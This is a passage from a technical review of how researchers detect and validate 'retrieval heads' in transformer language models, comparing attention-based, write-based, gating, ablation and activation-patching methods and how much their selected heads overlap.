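| Model | Heads ablated | After ablating LOCOS heads | After ablating attention-only heads |
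|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

In Qwen3-8B, the attention-only heads account for about half of the difference between LOCOS and the copying heads, and including what a head writes accounts for the rest. LOCOS also beat the attention-only control in Gemma-3-12B, but the two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

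Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Ablating 20 or 50 heads did more damage when the heads were chosen by attention alone, so attention was the better guide to a large set of important heads in this model. Gema and colleagues conclude that measuring the write makes detection more reliable across models, but not always stronger. Six models are enough to support that modest claim. The paper's headline figure of 0.292 for the strongest baseline excludes the attention-only control. The experiments also don't include HeadKV, CompressKV or QRHeads, so we don't know how LOCOS compares with the best attention-based detectors.

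### Whether the test is circular

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer. Removing them will lower that logit almost by definition, so a critic could say that the ablation only confirms what the score already measures.

Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the 50 lowest-ranked heads, all of which have negative scores. They argue that these heads also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from outside the needle. Ablating them left ROUGE-L close to its original level in all six models, about the same as ablating random heads. ROUGE-L should have fallen if contributions to the answer's logit mattered equally regardless of where they came from.

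This is reasonable evidence that the source of the push matters, but the control is confounded. By the paper's analysis, a head that reads the needle and pushes against the answer also gets a negative score. Removing such a head should help the model, which could offset the harm from removing others. The positive scores also form a long tail, with most heads near zero, so a comparison of top and bottom heads matched for the size of their contribution would help.

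A ROUGE-L of exactly zero means that the output shares no words with the correct answer, which could happen if the model had stopped producing sensible text. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated the same heads and tested the model on tasks without a needle: naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 popular factual questions, and doing sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level.

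They summarize this with a dissociation score, the proportional loss on NoLiMa minus the proportional loss on the other questions. A model that lost all its NoLiMa score and a tenth of its accuracy on the other questions would get 0.9. In every model, the best score for LOCOS heads was higher than the best for copying or random heads. The ablated models could evidently still recall facts and write answers. The other questions are all short, though, so the results don't rule out damage to other skills that a model needs only with long inputs, such as keeping track of the order of events.

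### Plain needles and harder questions

The heads that LOCOS finds on NoLiMa also matter for literal retrieval. When Gema and colleagues ablated them and ran the plain needle test, performance fell in five of the six models, though more slowly than on NoLiMa. We would expect this if the set includes both heads that copy the word they attend to and heads that write something else.

They then tried two benchmarks that they hadn't used for detection. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs. BABILong hides a simple story in a long text, and the model has to work out, for example, where a football is after a character has carried it through several rooms. The model can't find the answer by matching words, because every room appears many times.

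Ablating 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across all six models and both benchmarks, the results are more mixed:

- LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in 6 of the 12 cases, and a drop of at least 0.10 in 8 of them.
- Random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 cases.
- On MuSiQue, ablating copying heads did more damage than ablating LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.
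- On BABILong, ablating copying heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while ablating LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue draws on both literal and non-literal retrieval. That fits the results, but the pattern also depends on the model family, since in Qwen3 the write score did best on both benchmarks. Researchers therefore cannot safely assume that LOCOS will find the heads that matter most for a particular model and task.

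### Effects that pass through later layers

LOCOS measures only a head's direct push on the answer's logit and ignores the layers in between. Gema and colleagues list three sources of error:

- The model rescales the residual stream before the final step. This changes the size of all contributions at a step but has little effect on the ranking of heads.
- Later heads can read what the head wrote and amplify it, cancel it or move it elsewhere.
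- Feed-forward layers can turn an output that has nothing to do with the answer's direction into one that does.

The second and third errors mostly affect early heads. A head could be essential and still score zero if it found the Helsinki passage and marked it for later heads, or if it linked the question to the evidence before the answer began.

It is therefore unclear why high-scoring heads tend to be in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. The model may finish retrieval there, or the score may favor layers close to the output. Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer from examples of how the layers above transform its output. The high scores stayed mostly in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 also rose to the top.

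The correction only partly explains why LOCOS did worse than the attention-only control in that model. The corrected scores closed much of the gap when many heads were ablated, but when few were ablated, the uncorrected scores identified heads whose removal did more damage. A linear correction also can't reproduce what feed-forward layers do. Activation patching does capture their effects, but it takes much more compute and also favors late layers in the two models that Gema and colleagues checked.

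LOCOS is best suited to finding heads that rely on one marked span. If a distractor outside the needle also supports the answer, it raises the baseline and lowers the score of a head that gathers evidence from both places.

### Tracing an answer back through the whole model

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, had already used a method, AttnLRP, that takes the intermediate layers into account. It starts with the logit of the model's answer and divides it among the parts of the last layer that produced it. It then divides each part's share among that part's inputs, and so on back to the prompt. A head's share is its relevance to the answer. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass per answer, but its rules for dividing credit at non-linear steps are approximations.

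Kahardipraja and colleagues wanted to separate heads that use the prompt from heads that supply stored knowledge. One of their examples is a text saying that Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter. Asked for his occupation, a model could answer "firefighter" from the text or "boxer" from memory. For each head they compared two averages:

$$D_h=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{open}}R_h(y_{\text{text}})-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{closed}}R_h(y_{\text{memory}})$$

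$R_h$ is the head's total positive relevance. The open-book average uses prompts that contain a false answer, and the closed-book average uses questions that the model answers correctly from memory, without a text. The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads".

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 in-context heads reduced recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by copy score. Heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues selected on one dataset also mattered on another. But these results don't clearly show that their method detects retrieval better than the copy score does, because removing in-context heads also hurt the model's performance when it had no text to consult. Some of these heads evidently help the model understand the question.

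Kahardipraja and colleagues separated the two jobs by measuring how much relevance flows through each head's attention to particular tokens. "Task heads" have the most relevance on the question's tokens, and "retrieval heads" have the most on the answer's tokens in the text. Unlike LOCOS, this calculation includes attention from every position, so a head's score can include attention to the answer from before the model begins to write. Relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaked in later layers.

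They then tested whether each kind of head could produce its supposed effect in a prompt that did not call for it. The figures are recall for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3:

| Heads | Intervention | Random heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Take the heads' outputs from a question about one biography and insert them after another biography that has no question | 9.5% | 88.5% |
| Parametric | Take the outputs from a statement about one person and insert them into a question about another | 13.0% | 44.0% |
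| Retrieval | Force the heads to attend to a poem title hidden in a biography, with no question | 8.6% | 97.0% |

In the first test, the model answered the question the researchers had left out. In the second, it often gave a fact about the wrong person. Llama, for example, gave Helena Bonham Carter's occupation as computer scientist after the researchers inserted outputs from a statement about John Backus.

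The third test is the most directly relevant to retrieval. When the 40 heads were made to attend to "The Raven", the model wrote "The Raven", so their outputs carried the words they attended to. The intervention was extreme, since it multiplied the attention scores of the title's tokens by 1,000 before the softmax. The test shows what the heads can do together when forced, but not how often they do it without the intervention. It also suggests that they are largely copying heads, which is unsurprising because the detector measures relevance on the answer's own tokens and so requires an answer that appears in the text.

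Kahardipraja and colleagues also used these heads to work out where an answer came from. They measured how strongly each retrieval head writes the answer token at the last position of the prompt, which is close to the LOCOS calculation before it is split by position. A simple classifier trained on these values separated answers taken from the text from answers taken from memory, with an AUC between 94% and 98% in three models (50% would be chance). The heads' attention shows which part of the text the model is using, and combining it with these values identified the right source token in 84% to 97% of cases.

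### Heads that point and heads that write

LOCOS has to measure the logit of an answer token, which is awkward when a model must first find the right picture and then output something else about it, such as "yes" or "no". In a November 2026 study of vision-language models, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues replaced the logit with a small trained retriever.

Their detection task shows a model five or six photographs separated by unrelated text and asks which of four captions describes the one containing, say, a zebra. All four captions mention zebras, so the model has to find the right photograph. Park and colleagues score every head at the last mention of "zebra" in two ways:

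- The pointer score is the share of trials in which the head gives the correct photograph more attention than any other.
- The writer score is the share in which a retriever can identify the photograph from the head's output among 1,200 candidates. Each head has its own retriever, which consists of two linear layers that map the output and the candidate images into a shared space.

The pointer score works well as a search method. On Visual Haystacks, a benchmark of questions such as whether the image containing a sofa also contains a bottle, a single head picked the right image out of ten 79% to 84% of the time in four models. The best dedicated retriever that Park and colleagues tried was right 75% of the time.

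Where a head attends is still a weak indicator of what it passes on. Among heads with pointer scores between 0.30 and 0.40, writing scores near the top of the range were about four times those near the bottom. Fewer than half of the top 100 heads by pointer score are also in the top 100 by writing score.

Park and colleagues then removed heads by zeroing their outputs from the first mention of the object that identifies the image to the end of the prompt. They compared heads that were in both lists with heads that were in only one. The table shows the accuracy lost by LLaVA-OneVision-7B, in percentage points, beyond the loss from removing the same number of random heads:

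| Images | Heads removed | In both lists | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 21.3 | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.9 | 1.3 | -1.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 8.8 | 1.7 | -1.0 |

Removing heads in both lists also had the most consistent effect across the four main models, which come from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. The exception was InternVL3.5-8B, where removing 25 or more pointer-only heads did at least as much damage when there were five or more images.

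Park and colleagues conclude that the heads that matter both point and write. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the heads in both lists are also the better pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five of these heads that they removed rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 for pointing, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from stronger pointing. To isolate the effect of writing, they would have to compare heads that point equally well.

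The outputs of writer-only heads contain enough information to identify the right photograph, and most of it comes directly from that photograph's tokens. Yet removing these heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. A trained retriever can extract information that no later layer uses, so a high writer score on its own is weak evidence that a head contributes to the answer. LOCOS avoids this problem by using the model's own unembedding matrix, but it misses information that later layers use before it reaches the output.

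## The view that a retrieval head is one the model needs

The detectors in the previous sections score what a head does while the model retrieves, and researchers then ablate the top-scoring heads to check whether retrieval gets worse. A fifth definition makes this check the criterion, so a head counts as a retrieval head if removing or restricting it damages retrieval, regardless of its attention pattern.

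The simplest detector of this kind removes one head at a time. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of arbitrary pairs such as "scallops:84" and asked for the number paired with one of the words. A head's score is the accuracy the model loses when that head is removed.

Two of the studied heads work as a pair. A "gather head" in layer 16 attends only to nearby tokens and collects each entry of the list into the line break that ends it. An "aggregate head" in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to the correct line break and passes on what the gather head stored there. With 20 pairs in the list, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Neither would get a high copy score, because the gather head doesn't attend to distant text and the aggregate head attends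 to a line break instead of to "84".

### Restricting a head instead of removing it

In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) use a gentler intervention. To save memory, they look for heads that don't need access to the middle of a long text. They define retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". They call the rest streaming heads, which need only a small cache of fixed size.

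Removing a head and restricting its attention to nearby tokens can lead to opposite classifications. The model needs the gather head, so a removal test would classify it as a retrieval head. But the gather head reads only nearby tokens, so restricting it should change almost nothing, and a restriction test would classify it as a streaming head.

Since heads interact, Xiao and colleagues don't restrict them one by one. They give each set of shared keys and values a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of the output:

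$$\text{output}=g\cdot\text{full attention}+(1-g)\cdot\text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates, never the model's own weights. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in P_i}\left\lVert H^{\text{full}}_{i,j}-H^{\text{mixed}}_{i,j}\right\rVert^2+0.05\sum_h |g_h|$$

where $N$ is the number of training texts, $P_i$ is the set of positions where the model repeats the target words in text $i$, and $H$ is the model's final internal vector at a position. The first term grows when restricted heads change that vector, and the second charges every gate for staying open.

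To see how the terms trade off, consider a single head. Suppose that fully restricting it adds $c$ to the first term, and that partly restricting it changes the final vector in proportion. The total is then $c(1-g)^2+0.05g$, which is lowest at $g=1-0.025/c$, or at zero if $c$ is 0.025 or less. A head with $c=0.05$ gets a gate of 0.5, and one with $c=0.25$ gets 0.9. The gate therefore reflects how much the final vector depends on the head's access to distant text.

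Xiao and colleagues trained the gates on long texts about books, in which they hid ten random passkeys of 32 words each. The model had to repeat all ten at the end. During training, the restricted version of each head could attend only to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. In ordinary text, the model can predict most words from the last few sentences, so restricting a head rarely has a noticeable effect. Gates trained on ordinary text did worse in the team's tests. The procedure takes 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs.

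### From a twentieth of the heads to a quarter or half

Xiao and colleagues kept full attention for 25% of the heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B and for 50% of the key-value groups in a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. Under the copy score, 3% to 6% of heads qualify as retrieval heads.

The larger figures are the shares of heads that Xiao and colleagues chose to keep, not counts of retrieval heads they found. They set the threshold on the gates to match a given share, then test how well the model works. At these shares, both models did about as well on the needle test as with full attention. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama 2 and 1.67 for Llama 3. On 21 LongBench tasks, the Llama 3 model averaged 40.21 with half its groups restricted and 40.08 with none.

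With a quarter of its heads unrestricted, the Llama 2 model could still find a needle, but it did not match the full model on all tasks that involve distant text. It averaged 34.49, compared with 37.52 for the full model, and its score on a set of dialogue summaries fell from 42.10 to 33.10. Other methods did much worse with the same memory, the best averaging 29.78.

Key-value groups explain part of the gap between these shares and the share of heads that the copy score identifies, since Bayram's copying heads in Llama-3.1-8B were spread over 12% of its groups. But 12% is still far below 50%, and grouping can't explain the figure for Llama 2 7B, where heads don't share keys and values.

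Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the criterion. A head that copies a word from thousands of tokens away uses distant text, but so does a head that links the question to a passage, tracks which character is speaking, or compares the current word with an earlier occurrence. Restricting any of these heads to nearby text could change the final vector, though only the copying head has to attend to the word the model is about to write. The loss also doesn't measure whether the model still gives the right answer, so a head that alters the final vector without affecting the answer can keep its gate open.

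The criterion is narrower than it sounds in one respect, because the training loss covers only the repeated passkeys. A head that uses distant text only for summarizing would end up with a closed gate, which may be why dialogue summaries got so much worse.

Xiao and colleagues also compared their gates with attention patterns as ways to select heads, using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the same passkey data for both. The gates preserved passkey retrieval much better. Xiao and colleagues argue that attention scores don't account for the value vectors or the differences between layers. The test was close to the task on which they had trained the gates, so it is weaker evidence about other uses of long texts.

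How many heads a model needs also depends on what replaces the others. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by removing them one at a time, again testing with lists of pairs. The study kept the top 10, or 2%, and replaced the others with recurrent units, which compress everything read so far into a fixed-size memory. It then trained the new model to imitate the original.

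The hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval, compared with 49% for a version without any attention heads. On the lists of pairs alone, ten heads raised accuracy from 13.2% to 99.0%. DuoAttention's 25% to 50% is the share of heads that an existing model relies on for distant text, with no chance to adapt, whereas the 2% from Bick and colleagues is the share a model needs after retraining, when its other parts still have some memory of the distant text.

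### Activation patching and causal mediation

Removing a head eliminates all its effects, including those unrelated to retrieval. Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, records a head's output on one, and inserts it into the run on the other. If the prompts contain the same text and differ only in the question, the swap changes the part of the head's output that depends on the question and leaves the rest roughly unchanged.

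Causal mediation analysis uses such swaps to measure how much of an input's effect passes through a particular component. For retrieval, one could replace the passage that contains the answer. A head's indirect effect is then the part of the resulting change in the model's answer that passes through that head.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses the name for something simpler. Its purpose is to trace answers about illustrated documents back to the sentences and pictures that support them. The detector replaces the evidence with material of the same size from another document and scores each head by

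$$\text{IE}_h=\operatorname{mean}_{t}\left[M^{\text{clean}}_{t}-M^{\text{corrupt}}_{t}\right]$$

where $t$ runs over the main words of the question and answer, and $M_t$ is the head's attention from $t$ to the place where the evidence stands or stood. It then reduces the scores of heads that spread their attention evenly.

This "indirect effect" is a difference in attention, so it shows that the evidence causes the head to attend there, but not that the head's attention causes the answer. The score is therefore more like the question-attention score with its "N/A" correction than a test of whether the model needs the head.

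The paper compares this mediation score with mean attention, which divides a head's attention to the evidence by its attention to the whole document. In Qwen3-VL-30B, the top 20 heads for text and the top 20 for images shared 11 heads under the mediation score and 7 under mean attention. The top four for each shared one head under mediation and two under mean attention. The paper prefers mediation largely because it finds more heads that serve both text and images. The comparison didn't involve removing the heads, so it can't show which list the model depends on more.

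### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

An October 2026 study by Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, patches the heads' outputs and measures the answer. The model sees a record with a website's name and its IP address, and a question asks for one of the two. For a head $h$, the two main scores are

$$N(h)=\log p(y\mid E)-\log p(y\mid E,\;h\leftarrow C)$$

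$$S(h)=\log p(y\mid C,\;h\leftarrow E)-\log p(y\mid C)$$

$E$ is the prompt with a question asking for the address, $C$ is a control prompt with the same record but a question about whether the website is harmless, and $y$ is the first token of the address. The arrow means that the head's output at the last position comes from the other prompt. Necessity, $N$, is what the model loses on $E$ when the head's output comes from $C$. Sufficiency, $S$, is how much the head's output from $E$ promotes the address on $C$.

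Suppose the swap lowers the probability of $y$ from 0.90 to 0.45 in the address prompt, and the reverse swap raises it from 0.001 to 0.02 in the control prompt. Then $N$ is 0.69 and $S$ is 3.0, both in nats (natural-log units).

Kadir and colleagues first ablated every candidate head and patched the 50 whose removal did the most damage. They also calculated a head's selectivity, which is the damage that ablating it does on the address task minus the average damage on three other tasks: the harmlessness question, a question about what "IP" stands for, and simple addition. If ablating a head does 0.8 nats of damage on the address task and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the others, its selectivity is 0.6. Among heads with positive selectivity, they kept the 20 with the highest $N+S$. They then removed heads whose activity resembled retrieval when the question was only about vocabulary, which left between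 one and nine heads per model.

When they patched all the remaining heads in a model together, necessity and sufficiency came out very differently:

| Model | Necessity (nats) | Sufficiency (nats) | Sufficiency of random heads (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.103 | 9.35 | -1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.020 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.000 | 3.33 | -0.45 |
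| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.000 | 0.18 | -0.17 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, inserting the heads' outputs into the control prompt made the address more than 10,000 times as likely, but removing them from the address prompt made the address only about 10% less likely. In three of the models, the decrease from removing them rounds to zero.

The low necessity is probably due to these models having other ways to get the address to the output, at least when the swap affects only the last position. Kadir and colleagues instead say that the model is already almost certain of the answer, so there is little room for a drop. That is only partly right, because a log-probability of -0.0001 can still fall a long way. Near-certainty does hide small losses, since lowering the answer's lead over its rivals from 9.2 logits to 7.2 would change the log-probability only to about -0.0007. But a loss of nine logits would cut the probability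 to about a half, which would be easy to see.

These heads barely meet the strict criterion of need in most of the models. If single heads follow the same pattern, their $N+S$ ranking mostly reflects sufficiency, which measures what a head can do.

Positive selectivity also can't distinguish heads specialized for network addresses from heads that look things up in general, because none of the three comparison tasks requires the model to copy a different kind of fact from the text. The heads' behavior on new material suggests that their role is general. Kadir and colleagues trained classifiers on the heads' outputs to recognize when a model was retrieving an address, and these were at least 99.5% accurate on similar records. On ten hand-written examples, the classifiers for the five models caught all 25 cases of address retrieval but also wrongly flagged 13 of the 25 other cases. Four of the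 five flagged a question about a flight's gate number.

### What an ablation actually takes away

A definition by effect is only as reliable as the intervention used to measure that effect, and a small coding choice can change the whole ranking of heads. Another October 2026 study, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), tested this on GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads. The model was given four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

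GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix. Removing one head means setting its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The code that Huang was checking set 64 numbers to zero afterwards, when each number already combined contributions from all 12 heads. Both versions run without errors and produce a ranking, but the correlation between their scores was 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. Park and colleagues and *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), another study of vision-language models, both report zeroing heads before the multiplication, which is a useful detail to check in other papers.

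Whether a head appears necessary also depends on how the damage from ablating it is measured. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the word sequences right, but an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6. Huang used log-probability instead of accuracy, and it still changed in both tasks. Many needle tests start near 100% accuracy, so ablating a head may weaken the answer even if the score stays the same.

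Even a correct ablation has to leave something in the head's place, and researchers have chosen differently:

| Intervention | What the head still does |
|---|---|
| Set its output to zero | Nothing |
| Replace its output with an average | Adds the same vector whatever the text contains |
| Replace its query vector with an average | Reads from the whole text almost evenly |
| Restrict it to sinks and recent tokens | Works normally on nearby text |
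| Insert its output from another prompt | Passes on information from that prompt |

Park and colleagues consider zeroing a head's output a stricter test than masking its query vector, because a head with a masked query can still produce some output. Averaging the query vector, as Gema and colleagues did, can be more informative because it targets the head's choice of where to read, which is closer to what we usually mean by retrieval.

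Zeroing a head's output gives later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends replacing the output with its average instead, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on a single scale. They use pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, such as a true and a false statement. A dose of +1 leaves a component's activity as it was, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two prompts, and -1 gives it the value for the opposite prompt. Suppose a component's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. The halfway point is 4, so each unit of dose is worth 2, and setting the activity to zero is a dose of -2. Here, zeroing supplies wrong information about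 the statement, more strongly than the false statement would, rather than removing the component's information. Replacing the activity with its average over many prompts could give a dose anywhere on the scale, depending on the prompts.

### Spare heads and self-repair

A model can use a head and still do well without it. If two heads both copy the answer and either one is enough, removing one changes little, but removing both would make the model fail. A detector that removes heads one at a time will score both near zero.

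DuoAttention's gates reduce this problem because training adjusts them all together, but they don't solve it. If two heads have the same effect on the final vector, each with $c=0.025$ in the calculation above, the loss depends only on the sum of their gates, and the best sum is 1. Gates of 1 and 0 therefore give the same loss as gates of 0.5 and 0.5. Depending on the threshold and how training went, the detector might keep one of the heads, both or neither.

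In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found a similar ambiguity in real models. They trained gates on the heads of four Llama 3 models, using tasks in grammar, common sense and mathematics. Each time, they fitted the gates twice, once with slight pressure to keep heads and once with slight pressure to remove them. A head whose gate stays open despite the pressure to remove it helps with the task, one whose gate stays closed despite the pressure to keep it interferes, and one whose gate follows the pressure is irrelevant.

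Nam and colleagues repeated this ten times with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. No more than 1.5% of heads helped in every run on the grammar task, compared with 18% to 38% in mathematics. They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each enough for a task and overlap little. These weren't retrieval tests, but a retrieval detector based on a single training run could also pick out heads that another run would not.

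A head seems to become indispensable once its possible substitutes are gone. The gather and aggregate heads are an example. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and removed all heads except these two from the last two layers. The small model scored 66% on MMLU, where it had to give the letter of the right option. Without either head, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. In the full model, removing the aggregate head lowered accuracy on the list of pairs by about 24 points, a serious loss but far from total. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

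Spare heads are already at work before the ablation. Researchers use the term self-repair when later parts of the model change what they do afterwards. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when its authors ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer seemed to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect for single heads. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

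$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5), or 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in many later-layer heads of several model families. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted any simple rule could describe it. The model predicted some tokens better without the head.

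Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream's vector shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number, which strengthens the remaining signals. The size of this increase depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M at the tokens where it contributed most. Rescaling strengthened the remaining signals in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and in every case when they set it to zero.

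Ahmad and colleagues explain much of the rest differently. They argue that the components that seem to step in were already active, counteracting the signal that the researchers removed. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right answer's logit and a later "counterweight" subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 3 rather than 5. The difference of 2 counts as self-repair, although no component has switched on.

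This was tested by weakening the signal gradually. A backup component that switches on should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough, while a component that offsets the signal should change in proportion to it. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components responded linearly, and 52 of them offset the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between reasonably well. In GPT-2 small, the same held for seven of the ten heads that could be tested on a task about names. This is good evidence for offsetting components in short prompts, but further tests are needed to show whether retrieval over long texts works the same way.

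The two explanations have different consequences for the definition. If another head takes over the ablated head's work, ablation makes a useful head look unimportant. If a head that was counteracting the ablated head does so less after the ablation, the drop of 3 accurately measures the ablated head's value to the model, and its direct contribution of 5 overstates it.

### Random controls and groups of heads

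Removing any set of heads does some harm, so researchers need to know how much of the damage is due to the particular heads they chose. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* defines the effect of a head set as

$$E=\bar r-t$$

where $t$ is the model's score without the set and $\bar r$ is its average score over three ablations of random heads. The random sets contain the same number of heads from each layer and exclude retrieval heads. Matching by layer matters because some layers are more fragile than others, as Li and colleagues' image tests showed.

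A set of heads can pass this test even if not all of them retrieve. In Huang's experiment, ablating one of the top five heads raised the loss by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. The effect also held on examples that Huang hadn't used to choose the heads. But three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer. They may just help the model process words.

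Huang therefore tested whether ablating the heads hurt performance on the word sequences more than on addition. The difference was suggestive in the first run and weaker in a larger one, and it was not statistically significant in either, although the five heads chosen in a smaller model, DistilGPT2, did pass this test. The model clearly needs these heads, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs them specifically for copying.

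Removing many heads together reveals even less about each one. The masking results for copying heads, QRHeads and LOCOS heads mostly come from removing dozens at a time. Removing a set of 50 heads would do the same damage whether ten of them did all the retrieving or all 50 did. If only ten did, some of the other 40 might prepare information for them, and some might contribute nothing.

Removing the heads in a set one at a time doesn't establish which ones the model needs, because when two heads can substitute for each other, removing either alone may do little damage. Kadir and colleagues used a search that removed heads cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose removal did the most additional damage, and stopped after at most ten. The resulting sets did as much damage as the original sets of 20 but shared only three to five heads with them. The search could still miss a pair of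 perfect substitutes, because it considered only the 30 heads that did the most damage when removed alone.

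## How far the methods pick the same heads

Each definition produces its own ranking of a model's heads, and a head can do well in one ranking and badly in another. Three invented heads show how. Suppose a model answers a needle test in ten steps, and we measure each head in four ways:

| Measure | Head X | Head Y | Head Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in which the head copies | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | X |
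| Attention mass on the needle while answering | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | X |
| Attention mass on the needle from the question | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Y |
| Write score | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | Z |

Head X attends to each word of the needle as the model repeats it. Head Y attends to the needle while the model processes the question and does little afterwards. Head Z attends little to the needle, but the information it takes from there makes the answer much more likely. These attention patterns and effects don't establish which head is necessary, so a detector based on ablation could pick any of them. If X and Z rely on Y's earlier output to find the needle, removing Y might harm retrieval the most.

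Now suppose each detector selects two heads instead of one. Attention during the answer selects X and Y, question attention selects Y and Z, and the write score selects X and Z. Any two detectors share one head, which is the least they could share when choosing two heads from three. An overlap is therefore little evidence of agreement until we know how large it would be by chance.

### Yardsticks for overlap

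If two unrelated detectors each select $k$ of a model's $n$ heads, each head in one set has a $k/n$ chance of being in the other, so the sets share $k^2/n$ heads on average. In a model with 1,024 heads, two unrelated sets of 32 would share one head on average, and two sets of 64 would share four.

Some researchers report the Jaccard similarity instead, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

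$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{m}{2k-m}$$

The second form applies when both sets have $k$ heads and share $m$ of them. When the sets partly overlap, their Jaccard similarity is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared. For example, two sets of 64 heads with half their heads in common have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

Two methods can pick only a few of the same heads and still overlap more than chance predicts. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in language models, compares sets of ten heads and calculates that even moderate Jaccard values are highly significant. By the same calculation, two random sets of ten from a model with 1,152 heads would share two or more heads about 0.3% of the time. A significant overlap therefore shows that two detectors have something in common, but we would expect that anyway if both favor heads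 in the same layers.

A stricter benchmark is the overlap between heads that the same detector selects using different data. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their selection with new questions, any two top-64 QRHead sets shared 51 to 53 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 50 to 57 in Qwen2.5-7B. Another detector that measured the same property about as precisely should share roughly that many heads with QRHead.

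How well a method agrees with itself also depends on how hard the test is. Park and colleagues split their test examples in half and ranked heads by writer score on each half. When the retriever had to pick the right photograph out of 1,200, the two rankings shared 84 to 87 of their top 100 heads. When it had to choose only among the five or six photographs in the prompt, the rankings shared 61 to 71. Most heads did well on the easier test, and the best head beat the hundredth by no more than 4.3 percentage points, so small errors were enough to reorder them.

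### How much the selected sets share

The table collects the main comparisons between detectors. The chance levels and several of the Jaccard values follow from the formulas above.

| Detectors compared | Model | Heads in common | Expected by chance | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy score and question attention, top 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 (25%) | 1 (3%) | 0.14 |
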